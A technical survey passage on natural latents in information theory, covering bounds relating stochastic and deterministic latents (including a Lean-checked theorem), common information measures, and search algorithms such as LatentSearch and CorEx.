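The 9ε bound does hold if the analyst replaces KL divergence with Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the geometric argument works without an approximation. But the bound on H(Λ′|Λ) requires errors measured as mutual information, which can be large even when the Jensen–Shannon errors are small. In the earlier example of identical million-bit strings that appear in one row in a million, a constant latent has a mediation error of about 1 bit but a Jensen–Shannon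 error of at most a few millionths of a bit.

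## Optimizing a latent over small known distributions

When the joint distribution of two observables is a small table of known probabilities, an analyst can search for the best latent without sampling error. The search tries different conditional distributions P(Λ|X1,X2), calculates the errors exactly and keeps the latent with the lowest total error. After the resampling theorem failed, it was unclear whether a good stochastic latent guarantees a good deterministic one. Searches of this kind gave the first evidence that it does.

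The quantity to minimize is the sum of the three stochastic errors,

S(Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2).

If Λ is a function of the two observables, then H(Λ|X1,X2) is zero, so each stochastic redundancy error equals the corresponding deterministic error. We can therefore compare stochastic and deterministic latents using the lowest S over all latents and the lowest S over functions of the observables.

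Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, studied the same three errors for a problem in cryptography, where two people want to draw correlated random values without either learning more about the other's value than their own reveals. They treated each latent's errors as a point in three dimensions and proved that latents with at most |X1||X2| + 2 values are enough to cover every achievable combination of errors, where |X1| and |X2| are the numbers of values the observables can take. The limit is 6 values for two binary observables and 11 for two three-valued observables, so the search has a finite number of parameters.

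### A noisy copy of a coin flip

Gillen and Harwood searched over binary latents for two binary observables. In the case they analysed most fully, X1 is a fair coin flip and X2 is a copy of X1 that is wrong with probability q.

A constant and a copy of X1 are baseline latents for any distribution. The constant has no redundancy error, so its total error is I(X1;X2), which is 1 − h(q) bits here. The copy has no mediation error, so its total error is H(X1|X2), which is h(q) bits. The constant has the lower total when the observables are weakly related, and the copy does when they are strongly related. The totals are equal, at 0.5 bits, when the error rate is 11%.

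No other function of the two observables does better in this case. The four possible outcomes, one for each pair of values, form a cycle in which neighbours share a value of X1 or X2. Each time a function separates two neighbours, the sum of its redundancy errors rises by h(q)/2. Any function that isn't constant must separate neighbours in at least two places, so its redundancy errors add up to at least h(q), the same as the copy's.

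A stochastic latent can do better, as a calculation for several error rates shows:

| Error rate of the copy | Constant (bits) | Copy of X1 (bits) | Best binary latent (bits) | Best function ÷ best latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.21 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 1.44 |
| 11% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.82 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

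When the observables disagree 11% of the time, the best binary latent takes their shared value with 95% probability if they agree and is a fair coin flip if they disagree. Its mediation error is 0.07 bits and each redundancy error is 0.10 bits, for a total of about 0.27 bits. The same joint distribution arises if both observables are noisy copies of a hidden coin, each wrong 5.8% of the time. The hidden coin has no mediation error, but its redundancy errors add up to 0.36 bits, so accepting a little mediation error lowers the total.

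Gillen and Harwood put the peak ratio at 1.81792. The optimal latent is a root of a polynomial of degree six, which they found with Mathematica. They also showed that every small change to this latent increases the total error. They think, but did not prove, that no very different binary latent has a lower total. When the error rate exceeds 25%, the constant is the best latent of this form and the ratio is 1.

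Changing how often each observable is 1 did not seem to increase the ratio, but it can change which function is best. Suppose two alarms are both on 8% of the time, each is on alone 1% of the time, and both are off otherwise. A constant latent has a total error of 0.31 bits, a copy of one alarm has 0.125 bits, and a latent that records whether both alarms are on has 0.091 bits. Checking only the constant and the copies would therefore overestimate how much error is added by requiring the latent to be deterministic.

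### Larger tables and local optima

For observables with three values each, Gillen and Harwood ran two nested searches. The outer search looked for distributions with a high ratio, using Bayesian optimization to choose each new distribution to test based on earlier results. For each distribution, the inner search looked for the best stochastic and best deterministic latents. The largest ratios clustered near 1.79.

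A few ratios were higher, but they came from inner searches that had stopped at a poor local optimum, a latent that no small change improves although a quite different latent has a lower total. Gillen and Harwood found many local optima, and the problem quickly got worse as the number of values each observable could take increased. Stopping at a poor local optimum makes the ratio look too high if it happens in the search for a deterministic latent, and can hide a high ratio if it happens in the search for a stochastic one.

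When the latent must be a function of the observables, an analyst can avoid local optima by trying every possibility, but only in small tables. Functions that group the outcomes in the same way are equivalent, so the analyst only has to try each grouping once. The four outcomes of two binary observables allow 15 groupings, the nine outcomes of a 3×3 table allow 21,147, and the 16 outcomes of a 4×4 table allow more than 10 billion.

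The baselines also become less useful in larger tables. Gillen and Harwood had hoped to prove that the total error of any stochastic latent is at least some fixed fraction of

min[ I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) ],

the lowest total among the constant and the two copies. This would have settled the whole question, because one of those three latents would always be nearly good enough. A reader's counterexample ruled it out. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k random bits whose first k bits are identical and whose remaining bits are independent. All three baselines cost k bits, which can be as large as we like, but the shared half of the strings is an exact natural latent with no error at all.

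The counterexample shows that a search has to include functions other than the baselines, but it is consistent with the wider conjecture because the shared half is itself a function of the observables. Even a 3×3 table can require other functions. Suppose a fair coin determines whether both observables are 0 or each is independently 1 or 2 with equal probability. The best baseline then has an error of 0.5 bits, while a latent that records the coin flip has zero error.

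### What a bounded ratio would allow

A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives an example of how a stochastic latent might be replaced. Temperature affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Someone who has observed one of these learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the other, but neither determines the temperature itself. If both change at about the same temperature, we can replace the latent with a single bit for whether it is below that temperature, and either observable nearly determines that bit.

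If such a replacement always exists with only a modest increase in error, analysts can limit their search to functions of the data, which need no model of P(Λ|X1,X2). A bound on the ratio also lets them rule out latents below a certain error. For example, if the best function has a total error of 0.7 bits and the ratio never exceeds 7, every latent, stochastic or not, has a total error of at least 0.1 bits.

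The ratio is 1 when at least two of the three errors are exactly zero. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran proved that if any latent has three zero errors, then so does some latent that each observable determines exactly. They also proved that, among latents with two zero errors, the smallest possible third error is the same for deterministic and stochastic latents. For the noisy copy, a stochastic latent can therefore beat the constant and the copies only if at least two of its errors are nonzero.

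### A machine-checked theorem

In August 2026, Lorell published a proof that does not rely on the refuted resampling step. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function f(X1,X2) whose total error satisfies

S(f) ≤ C × S(Λ)

for every latent Λ, where C is the same for all distributions. In the first version, C was 1771.

Lorell spent about a month developing the proof with large language models and wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every logical step. He did not publish a prose version, because he considered the proof unfit for human readers.

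Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. A reader checked this using his own formal version of the conjecture, which he had already written without AI. After he added a small amount of connecting code, he found that Lorell's proof established his version too.

Other contributors soon improved the constant and also looked for distributions that force it to be large:

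| Result | Value | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Lorell's first upper bound | 1771 | Lean, plus the independently written statement |
| Later upper bounds | 698, then 517 | Lean |
| Further reduction | 96 | Submitted as a change to the Lean code |
| Lowest reported upper bound | Below 7 | Lean, with the argument rewritten as a single proof |
| Early lower bound | 1.948 | Reported with public code |
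| Highest reported lower bound | Above 2 | Interval arithmetic and exact fractions, not Lean |

An AI model reviewing the version with 698 rebuilt the proof successfully, but noted that the main theorem in the code still had the constant 1771. This matters to users who rely on the main theorem, because the headline constant of 698 comes from a different part of the program.

Together, the latest results put the best possible constant between 2 and 7. The difference from 1771 matters in practice. For the noisy copy with an error rate of 11%, the best function has a total error of 0.5 bits. A constant of 1771 guarantees only that every latent has a total error of at least 0.0003 bits. A constant of 7 raises this lower bound to 0.07 bits, about a quarter of the 0.28 bits that the best binary latent achieves.

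The lower bound also shows that numerical searches over small distributions can underestimate the constant. Lorell repeatedly found a ratio of about 1.838 in his tests, close to Gillen and Harwood's 1.82, and expected the true constant to be near that value. The distribution that gives a ratio above 2 uses 30 points on a circle, far larger than the 3×3 tables in the earlier search. For binary variables, a separate Lean proof reportedly gives an upper bound of 2, so the constant may be lower for small tables than for large ones.

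The precise thermometers from earlier help explain why. With errors of 0.01°C, using a third reading as the latent for the first two gives a total error of 0.62 bits. The third reading is a blurred version of the temperature, with no sharp boundaries. Rounding the first reading creates boundaries. Even with the best step, about 0.05°C, the rounded reading has a mediation error of 0.51 bits and a redundancy error of 0.74 bits, which together are about twice the total for the third reading. A circle also has no natural place for a boundary.

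Another contributor has used an AI model to extend the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on their number. The first version of the Lean proof covered only weak redundancy, where all the observables but one determine the latent. The contributor noticed the mistake after announcing the result and later added strong redundancy and the cases in between.

None of these results gives an efficient way to find the function. An analyst can try every grouping in a small table, but a search over a larger one may miss the function that the theorem guarantees. A poor search result is therefore not evidence that every stochastic latent is poor.

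### Why an exact cap on mediation error fails

The theorem limits the sum of the errors. It cannot be strengthened to guarantee a function whose mediation error is no higher than the stochastic latent's and whose redundancy errors are at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's, because the noisy copy shows that no fixed multiple works.

Let Λ reveal X1 with probability r, independently of everything else, and otherwise show a blank. When Λ is blank, X1 and X2 remain as dependent as before, so the mediation error is (1 − r)(1 − h(q)). Given X1, Λ adds no information about X2, so one redundancy error is zero. The other is r h(q), because Λ reveals X1 with probability r.

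Suppose the error rate is 11% and r is 1%. Λ then has a mediation error of 0.495 bits and redundancy errors that add up to 0.005 bits. A constant has a mediation error of 0.5 bits, just above the cap. Every other function has redundancy errors that add up to at least 0.5 bits, 100 times the total for Λ. This ratio is 1/r, so it grows without limit as r approaches zero.

The sum of the errors for Λ is a weighted average of the sums for the constant and the copy, so it can't be lower than both. Λ has an advantage only when the analyst requires a mediation error slightly below the constant's.

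Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran give a geometric explanation. They proved that the region of achievable errors is convex once it is extended to include every point at least as large as an achievable one in all three errors. Tossing a coin to choose between two latents, and recording which one was used, gives errors on the line between those of the two latents. The functions of two binary observables give at most 15 separate points, so a cap can fall in a gap between them and force the analyst to move to a distant point.

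Allowing the function slightly more mediation error than Λ closes the gap in this example. With an allowance of 0.005 bits, the constant function qualifies. If the function may have twice Λ's mediation error, the ratio of redundancy errors in this family never exceeds 2. Whether some version with an allowance holds for every distribution is an open question.

With a constant of 7, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.05 bits guarantees that a function exists with a total error of at most 0.35 bits, but all of that could be mediation error. An analyst who needs the mediation error to stay below a threshold should therefore check it for the chosen function.

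### When the table comes from data

The probabilities in a table are often estimates. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran limited how much this can matter. If two joint distributions have a total variation distance of t, then for the same P(Λ|X1,X2), each of the three errors differs between them by at most

2h(t) + t log₂ max(|X1|, |X2|) bits.

For the noisy copy with an error rate of 11%, about 3300 rows give an average distance of 0.01 between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities. The limit on the change in each error is then 0.17 bits, which is larger than any of the best latent's three errors. The actual change is usually much smaller; for example, the estimated error of the copy latent typically differs from the true value by about 0.016 bits.

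This limit holds for all latents at once, including the one a search selects. The typical change does not apply to the selected latent, because a search tends to pick latents whose estimated errors happen to be too low. The analyst should therefore estimate the selected latent's errors on fresh rows.

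## Common information and the LatentSearch algorithm

Information theorists studied redundancy and mediation separately long before anyone combined them in the definition of a natural latent. In the 1970s they proposed two measures of what a pair of observables has in common, which Yu and Tan (2022) review in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*:

- The Gács–Körner common information is the largest entropy of any variable that each observable determines exactly. It is the maximum of H(f1(X1)) over functions for which f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1.
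- Wyner's common information is the least information that a perfect mediator must carry about the pair. It is the minimum of I(X1,X2;Λ) over latents with I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0.

The mutual information I(X1;X2) is at least the Gács–Körner quantity and at most Wyner's. I(X1;X2) minus the Gács–Körner quantity is the smallest mediation error of any perfectly redundant latent. Wyner's quantity minus I(X1;X2) is the smallest total stochastic redundancy error of any perfect mediator. Yu and Tan show that if either difference is zero, the other is too. In that case, an exact natural latent exists.

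### A table with two blocks

Here is a joint distribution with an exact natural latent:

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X1 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Either observable alone determines which block the pair is in, and the observables are independent within each block. The block is therefore an exact natural latent with 1 bit of entropy, and all three quantities equal 1 bit.

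For any table of known probabilities, we can find the Gács–Körner variable by drawing a line between a value of X1 and a value of X2 whenever the two can occur together. The variable records which connected group of values the pair belongs to. This makes it extremely fragile, because a single line between two groups merges them. Suppose we move 0.1% of the probability out of the blocks and spread it evenly over the eight empty cells:

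| Distribution | Gács–Körner (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two blocks, 0.1% outside | 0 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Coin flip and a copy with 11% errors | 0 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The Gács–Körner quantity drops from 1 bit to zero, although the block that X1 falls in is still an excellent latent, with no mediation error and a redundancy error of 0.011 bits. Yu and Tan note that the quantity is also zero for correlated normal variables. If one person sees the X1 values and another sees the X2 values, and their chance of disagreeing must approach zero, they cannot agree on more bits per draw than the Gács–Körner quantity, even over a long sequence of independent draws.

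No sample can therefore show that this quantity is above zero. If the probability outside the blocks is one in a million, a sample of 10,000 rows has a 99% chance of containing no such case, and the observed frequencies then give about 1 bit instead of zero. If the data are so sparse that no value of either observable repeats in 10,000 rows, every row forms its own group and the estimate is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, even if the observables are independent.

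The question can be answered if we allow a tolerance. Suppose the analyst chooses the two blocks in advance, and none of 10,000 sampled rows falls outside them. Then, with 95% confidence, the probability that a row falls outside the blocks is below 0.03%, and Fano's inequality limits the redundancy error to 0.004 bits.

*Wyner's Common Information* (2013) extends Wyner's definition to any number of observables. It shows that adding an observable never lowers Wyner's quantity and never raises the Gács–Körner quantity, so the gap between them never shrinks.

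### Why the smallest mediator is hard to find

Wyner's common information is much less sensitive to small probabilities but much harder to compute. So is the common entropy from *Exact Common Information* (Kumar, Li and El Gamal, 2014), which is the smallest H(Λ) of any perfect mediator and is never less than Wyner's common information.

Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute*, proved that computing either quantity is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution. A perfect mediator splits the table into pieces, one for each value of Λ. Since the observables are independent within each piece, the piece's nonzero cells form a rectangle, meaning every combination of some set of rows with some set of columns. Finding a good mediator therefore involves finding large rectangles of nonzero cells, which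 is known to be hard. Replacing the zeros with tiny probabilities does not make the problem easier.

The result also rules out efficient approximation, but only at high precision. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists assume, no efficient general method can compute Wyner's quantity to within 0.0000125 bits, or common entropy to within 0.005 bits, for a table with 100 nonzero cells. A fast method with an error of 0.05 bits may still exist.

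### The LatentSearch objective

Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues (2020), in *Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference*, approximate common entropy with an algorithm called LatentSearch. Instead of requiring perfect mediation, it looks for a latent that minimizes

I(X1;X2|Λ) + βH(Λ),

where β sets the price of each bit of entropy in the latent. Redundancy does not appear in this formula, but we can rewrite it as

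βI(X1;X2) + (1 − β) I(X1;X2|Λ) + β[ I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + H(Λ|X1,X2) ].

The first term doesn't depend on the latent. The rest is a weighted sum of the mediation error, the two stochastic redundancy errors and any randomness in Λ that the observables don't determine. For β between 0 and 1, the objective is therefore lowest for an exact natural latent, if one exists. When the latents are functions of the observables, the objective with β = ½ ranks them by the same total error as the search over small distributions.

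### One update by hand

LatentSearch takes the joint table P(X1,X2) as its input and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose how many values Λ can take, and start with random probabilities q(λ|x1,x2).
2. Use the table to average these into q(λ|x1), q(λ|x2) and q(λ).
3. Replace q(λ|x1,x2) with q(λ|x1) q(λ|x2) / q(λ)^(1−β), rescaled so that the probabilities for each pair (x1,x2) sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

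Take the table with two blocks, a latent with values 0 and 1, and β = ½. To keep the arithmetic short, let the starting probability that Λ = 1 be 0.6 everywhere in the first block and 0.3 everywhere in the second. The overall probability is then 0.45. For a pair in the first block, the new weights are

- 0.6 × 0.6 / √0.45 = 0.537 for Λ = 1, and
- 0.4 × 0.4 / √0.55 = 0.216 for Λ = 0.

After rescaling, the probability that Λ = 1 is 0.537/0.753 = 0.71. Further updates quickly separate the blocks:

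| Updates | P(Λ = 1) in first block | P(Λ = 1) in second block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.9996 | 0.00001 |

The objective falls from 1.43 bits to 0.50, the lowest possible value. But if we start from 0.9 and 0.8, the same updates push both probabilities to 1, so the latent becomes a constant and the objective settles at 1 bit. LatentSearch can therefore miss a natural latent even when an exact one exists, so the analyst should run it from many starting points.

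### What convergence guarantees

Kocaoglu and colleagues proved that any point where the updates no longer change the latent is a stationary point of the objective, where small changes to the latent have no first-order effect on the objective. For β = 1, they also proved that the algorithm converges to a local minimum or a saddle point unless it starts at a local maximum. In that proof, they treat each update as two successive minimizations, neither of which can raise the objective.

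This guarantee has limited use because at β = 1 the mediation error has no weight in the rewritten objective, so a constant latent is already optimal. For smaller values of β, the evidence is experimental. Kocaoglu and colleagues report that the algorithm always converged when β was at most 1.

To estimate common entropy, they run the algorithm for many values of β, discard every latent whose mediation error exceeds a small tolerance, and keep the remaining latent with the lowest entropy. The results for all values of β trace a curve of mediation error against latent entropy, which may be more useful to an analyst than any single point on it.

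An earlier version of the work, *Entropic Latent Variable Discovery* (Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2018), compared LatentSearch with gradient descent when each observable had five values. LatentSearch converged in about 200 updates (0.01 seconds), while gradient descent took 350,000 steps (27 seconds) and found worse latents.

### Separating a hidden cause from a direct one

Kocaoglu and colleagues wanted to know whether two correlated variables affect each other directly or only share a hidden cause. They assume that hidden causes are simple, and that a direct effect does not pass entirely through a simple intermediate variable. Under these assumptions, low common entropy suggests a hidden cause, and high common entropy suggests a direct effect.

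Kocaoglu and colleagues proved a version of this for the number of values a latent takes. If the observables have m and n values, almost no distribution with a direct effect has a perfect mediator with fewer than min(m, n) values. For entropy, they proved a similar result only for two-valued observables, in the limit as the hidden cause's entropy approaches zero. The general case is a conjecture supported by simulations. In one simulation, they drew 500 distributions with a direct effect and 500 without, over observables and a hidden cause with 20 values each. They ran LatentSearch from 40 starting points for each distribution, with a tolerance of 0.001. The classification was almost perfect when the hidden cause had less than 3.5 bits of entropy, although they gave the classifier the true upper limit on that entropy.

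Real data have no such limit, so Kocaoglu and colleagues ran LatentSearch on the Tübingen collection of real cause-and-effect pairs. For most pairs, the common entropy was at least 80% of the smaller of H(X1) and H(X2), so they adopted 80% as the threshold for a direct effect.

The 2018 version applies the same threshold to census records of 45,222 people, using all 28 pairs of eight attributes. These are some of the results:

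| Pair | Lowest latent entropy found (bits) | Smaller entropy of the pair (bits) | Ratio | Direct link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sex | 0.17 | 0.77 | 22% | No |
| Education, occupation | 2.26 | 2.92 | 78% | No |
| Native country, occupation | 0.67 | 0.82 | 81% | Yes |
| Relationship, sex | 0.91 | 0.91 | 100% | Yes |

The resulting network differed by only one link from the one a standard method found. But five of the 28 pairs have ratios between 75% and 85%, so a slightly different threshold would change the network. Kocaoglu and colleagues point out that a threshold of 100% would remove every link.

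The ratio is also a poor measure of whether a natural latent exists. Race and sex may have a low ratio because they are almost independent, which leaves little for a latent to explain. A better measure is the difference between the latent's entropy and the mutual information, H(Λ) − I(X1;X2). For a perfect mediator, this difference equals the sum of the latent's stochastic redundancy errors and the randomness left in it once X1 and X2 are known. A large difference still does not prove that no good latent exists, because LatentSearch may have stopped at a poor local optimum.

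### When the table comes from a sample

LatentSearch treats its input table as exact, so it fits sampling noise as well as real dependence. The census data have 16 levels of education and 14 occupations. If the two were independent, a table built from 45,222 rows would still have about 0.003 bits of mutual information on average. The tolerance in that experiment was 0.0005 bits, so the latent would need extra entropy just to account for noise.

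Kocaoglu and colleagues allow for this when they use common entropy to improve the PC algorithm, which builds a causal network from conditional independence tests. Their version rejects a proposed mediator if its entropy is below the estimated common entropy of the pair. Two independent variables need no mediator, but their estimated common entropy is rarely zero, so their version treats an empty mediator as having 10% of the lower of the two observables' entropies.

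*Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference* (2020) tested this check on 100 random networks of ten variables with eight values each. In small samples, the algorithm with the check found links much more accurately than the original algorithm. In the comments NeurIPS published with the paper, one reviewer objected that small samples also distort estimates of common entropy, and that no theory shows the check reduces mistakes. Another reviewer was concerned about the number of settings the user must choose.

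An analyst can reduce the problem by setting the tolerance above the dependence expected from noise and by measuring the chosen latent's errors on rows the search did not use.

### Latent class models

Latent class models are an older way to find a discrete latent. They assume that each row belongs to a hidden class and that the observables are independent within each class. This independence is called local independence, which is another name for mediation. To fit the model, the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm calculates the probability that each row belongs to each class, uses these probabilities to re-estimate the size of each class and the distribution of each observable within it, and repeats.

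For two observables, one round of EM is the LatentSearch update with β = 0. EM therefore reduces the mediation error without regard to the latent's entropy or redundancy. This explains why, when Kocaoglu and colleagues ran EM on the latents that LatentSearch had found, the mediation errors moved towards zero but the entropies rose.

Two observables are usually too few to identify the classes. For the noisy copy with an 11% error rate, a two-class model fits perfectly whether the class is X1, X2, or the hidden coin that both observables copy imperfectly. The hidden coin has the smallest redundancy errors of the three, but EM maximizes only the likelihood, which is the same for all of them.

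With more observables, local independence can fail visibly. Analysts commonly check it by comparing the observed table for each pair of observables with the table the fitted model predicts. Suppose the model predicts that two yes-or-no answers agree in 800 of 1000 rows, split equally between yes and no, but they agree in 840. Pearson's chi-square statistic for this pair is 10, above the usual 5% cutoff of 3.84. Because the model was fitted to the same rows, it is safer to find the cutoff by simulating data from the model and refitting it. The KL divergence between the two tables is only 0.008 bits, so a model can clearly fail the check even when the error is small.

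Passing the check is weak evidence of mediation. For example, if the observables are two independent fair coin flips and a record of whether they match, every pair is independent. A model with a single class then predicts all three pairwise tables perfectly, but its mediation error is 1 bit.

The fit of the whole model is more informative because it bounds the mediation error. If we use the model to assign classes to real rows, the mediation error is at most the KL divergence from the true distribution of the observables to the model's. This divergence is the model's expected log loss minus the joint entropy of the observables. Held-out rows give a good estimate of the log loss, but to show that the mediation error is small, we also need a lower bound on the joint entropy, which is hard to get when the observables have many values.

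### Neural searches

Tables are impractical for images or text, so several researchers have used neural networks to search for common information. *Learning with Succinct Common Representation Based on Wyner's Common Information* (2019) trains a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder computes latents from the data and a decoder reconstructs the data from them. One latent is common to both observables, and each observable also has a local latent for its own details. The training objective penalizes an upper bound on the information in the common latent, which pushes those details into the local latents.

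*Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2022) instead looks for a latent that each observable determines on its own. It reports no known efficient earlier method for high-dimensional data. The method measures usable information, which depends on what the network can extract, so a failure to find a common variable may reflect the network's limits. *Efficient Solvers for Wyner Common Information with Application to Multi-Modal Clustering* (2024) develops faster algorithms for Wyner's problem and uses them to group data that come in several forms, such as images with captions.

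A network of this kind can produce a candidate latent, but its training loss does not bound the latent's errors. If the decoder generates the observables independently given Λ, mediation holds in the model by design. On real images, the bound from the model's fit again requires the entropy of the images, which is unknown. The analyst can still bound the redundancy error by rounding the latent and predicting it from each observable on held-out data.

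## Total correlation explanation: searching across many observables

LatentSearch works on a table with a cell for every combination of values. A personality survey with 50 questions and five possible answers to each has 5^50 (about 10^35) combinations, which is too many to tabulate. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) introduced CorEx, a search that needs only the relationship between the latent and each observable separately.

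CorEx looks for the latent that explains the most total correlation, which it measures as

TC(X) − TC(X|Λ) = Σ I(Xi;Λ) − I(X;Λ),

where X stands for all the observables together. Since TC(X) does not depend on the latent, maximizing this quantity minimizes the mediation error. A complete copy of the data would achieve the maximum, so the analyst limits Λ to a few values, often two. The search then proceeds as follows:

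1. Give each row random probabilities q(λ|x) for the values of Λ.
2. Average these over the rows to get q(λ), and over the rows with each answer to each question to get q(λ|xi).
3. Replace q(λ|x) with q(λ) × ∏ [q(λ|xi)/q(λ)]^αi / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities for the row sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities settle.

The weight αi, between 0 and 1, controls how much observable i affects the latent. Suppose Λ has two equally common values, and three of a person's answers each give Λ = 1 a probability of 0.8. If these answers have weight 1 and the others have weight 0, the new unnormalized probabilities are ½ × 1.6³ = 2.05 for Λ = 1 and ½ × 0.4³ = 0.03 for Λ = 0. Their sum, Z, is 2.08, so the new probability that Λ = 1 is 98.5%.

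For fixed weights, the updates never lower the objective, but they can stop at a local optimum. When every weight is 1, the updates are the same as the EM updates for a latent class model, so, like EM, they ignore redundancy. To find several latents at once, CorEx gradually shifts the weights until each observable belongs to the latent it shares the most information with. The computation per update is proportional to the product of the numbers of latents, observables and rows.

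### Surveys, genomes and newsgroups

Ver Steeg and Galstyan ran CorEx on a survey in which about 10,000 people rated 50 statements. Psychologists had designed the statements to measure five personality traits, such as extraversion. CorEx sorted the statements into five groups that exactly matched the psychologists' groups. None of the other clustering methods did, even though the researchers specified the number of groups for them.

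In DNA data with 4170 variants from 952 people, one latent picked out everyone from Oceania and no one else. Others matched gender and Native American ancestry almost perfectly. In 18,846 newsgroup posts, CorEx found 326 latents from the 10,000 most common words. One of them corresponded to a cryptography newsgroup. It flagged 55% of the group's posts, and 90% of the posts it flagged came from that group. Three others identified the posts of individual authors perfectly, because these authors used long signatures that the data cleaning had not removed.

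These matches show that CorEx can find meaningful groups, but they do not measure either error. In one simulation, each of c observables revealed a one-bit latent with probability 2/c and was otherwise blank. For c = 50, a single observable leaves 0.96 bits of the latent unknown, so the latent fails strong redundancy. CorEx still found the correct groups as the number of observables grew, while the other methods got worse.

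### Linear CorEx and sample size

Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2017), in *Low Complexity Gaussian Latent Factor Models and a Blessing of Dimensionality*, developed a version for normal distributions that assumes the latents Λ1, ..., Λm are independent and each observable depends on only one of them. They proved that a joint normal distribution has this form exactly when TC(X|Λ) + TC(Λ) = 0 and the latents are also independent given any single observable.

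Linear CorEx makes each latent a weighted sum of the observables plus random noise, and searches for weights that make TC(X|Λ) + TC(Λ) small. The noise keeps the information in each latent finite. The method does not need to construct the full covariance matrix, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of observables.

Ver Steeg and Galstyan also derived a lower limit on the number of samples that any method needs to assign every observable to the correct latent. With 64 latents and a signal one-tenth as strong as the noise in each observable, their formula gives:

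| Observables | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 584 | 300 |
| 1,024 | 218 |
| 4,096 | 129 |
| Unlimited | 89 |

The limit falls because each extra observable provides more evidence about the same 64 latents, but meeting the limit does not guarantee success. In a test with 300 samples, Linear CorEx was the only method that improved as observables were added, and its results were still far worse than the limit allows. Ver Steeg and Galstyan do not know whether a better method exists or whether the true requirement is higher.

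Extra observables help with weak redundancy more than with strong redundancy. With 4096 observables, each latent has 64. When 63 of them are known, the last one adds only 0.010 bits of information about the latent, but when just one is known, the other 63 add 1.4 bits.

Real data are rarely exactly normal, but *Efficient Covariance Estimation from Temporal Data* (2019) reports that Linear CorEx can also work on non-normal data. An overview, *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (2017), reports that Linear CorEx estimated the covariances of stock returns better than a standard method when there were few samples.

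### Ranking latents without knowing their errors

CorEx looks only at mediation, but the same quantities can rank latents by both errors together. If Λ is a function of the observables, then I(X;Λ) = H(Λ). Write S for the sum of the I(Xi;Λ). The mediation error is then

TC(X|Λ) = TC(X) − S + H(Λ),

and the deterministic redundancy errors add up to nH(Λ) − S. The total error is therefore

TC(X) + (n + 1)H(Λ) − 2S.

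TC(X) is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on the joint distribution of all the observables. But it is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The comparison then depends only on each latent's entropy and its mutual information with each individual observable.

Suppose we have ten patches from each photograph of a bike and two candidate latents, both computed from the full set of patches. One is the paint colour, with ten equally common values. The other records only whether the paint is light or dark:

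| | Colour | Light or dark |
|---|---|---|
| H(Λ) (bits) | 3.32 | 1.00 |
| S (bits) | 32.0 | 9.8 |
| Sum of redundancy errors (bits) | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Total error (bits) | TC(X) − 27.5 | TC(X) − 8.6 |

Colour has the larger redundancy errors, but its total error is 18.9 bits lower, whatever TC(X) is.

A finite sample can guarantee this ranking. If R is the sum of the redundancy errors, the total error can also be written as

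TC(X) − (n − 1)H(Λ) + 2R.

Since R cannot be negative, the total for "light or dark" is at least TC(X) − 9 bits, even if every patch reveals it perfectly. For colour, we need an upper bound on R, which classifiers can provide. If their held-out losses add up to 1.2 bits on 10,000 photographs, Hoeffding margins for all ten patches raise this to about 2.8 bits at 95% confidence. The total for colour is then at most TC(X) − 24.2 bits, so colour is better by at least 15 bits. (This treats the two entropies as known, because they are easy to estimate.)

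The ranking does not show that colour is a good latent. Its total error is 2.5 bits if TC(X) is 30 bits, but 2972.5 bits if TC(X) is 3000 bits. The total can also hide that a latent fails completely for some observables. A fair random bit that is determined by each of six of the ten patches and independent of the other four has a total error 1 bit lower than a constant's.

Small biases can also add up across many observables. In the DNA data, if each variant has three possible values, the plug-in estimate of its information with an unrelated two-valued latent averages about 0.0015 bits. Over 4170 variants, this adds 6.3 bits to S. A fair comparison therefore requires held-out rows.

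### Maximizing summed information at fixed entropy

In *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, Daniel C uses the same relationships to propose a simpler search that fixes the latent's entropy and maximizes S. At fixed entropy, each extra bit of S lowers the mediation error and the sum of the redundancy errors by one bit each. Choosing a higher entropy generally allows a smaller mediation error but leads to larger redundancy errors.

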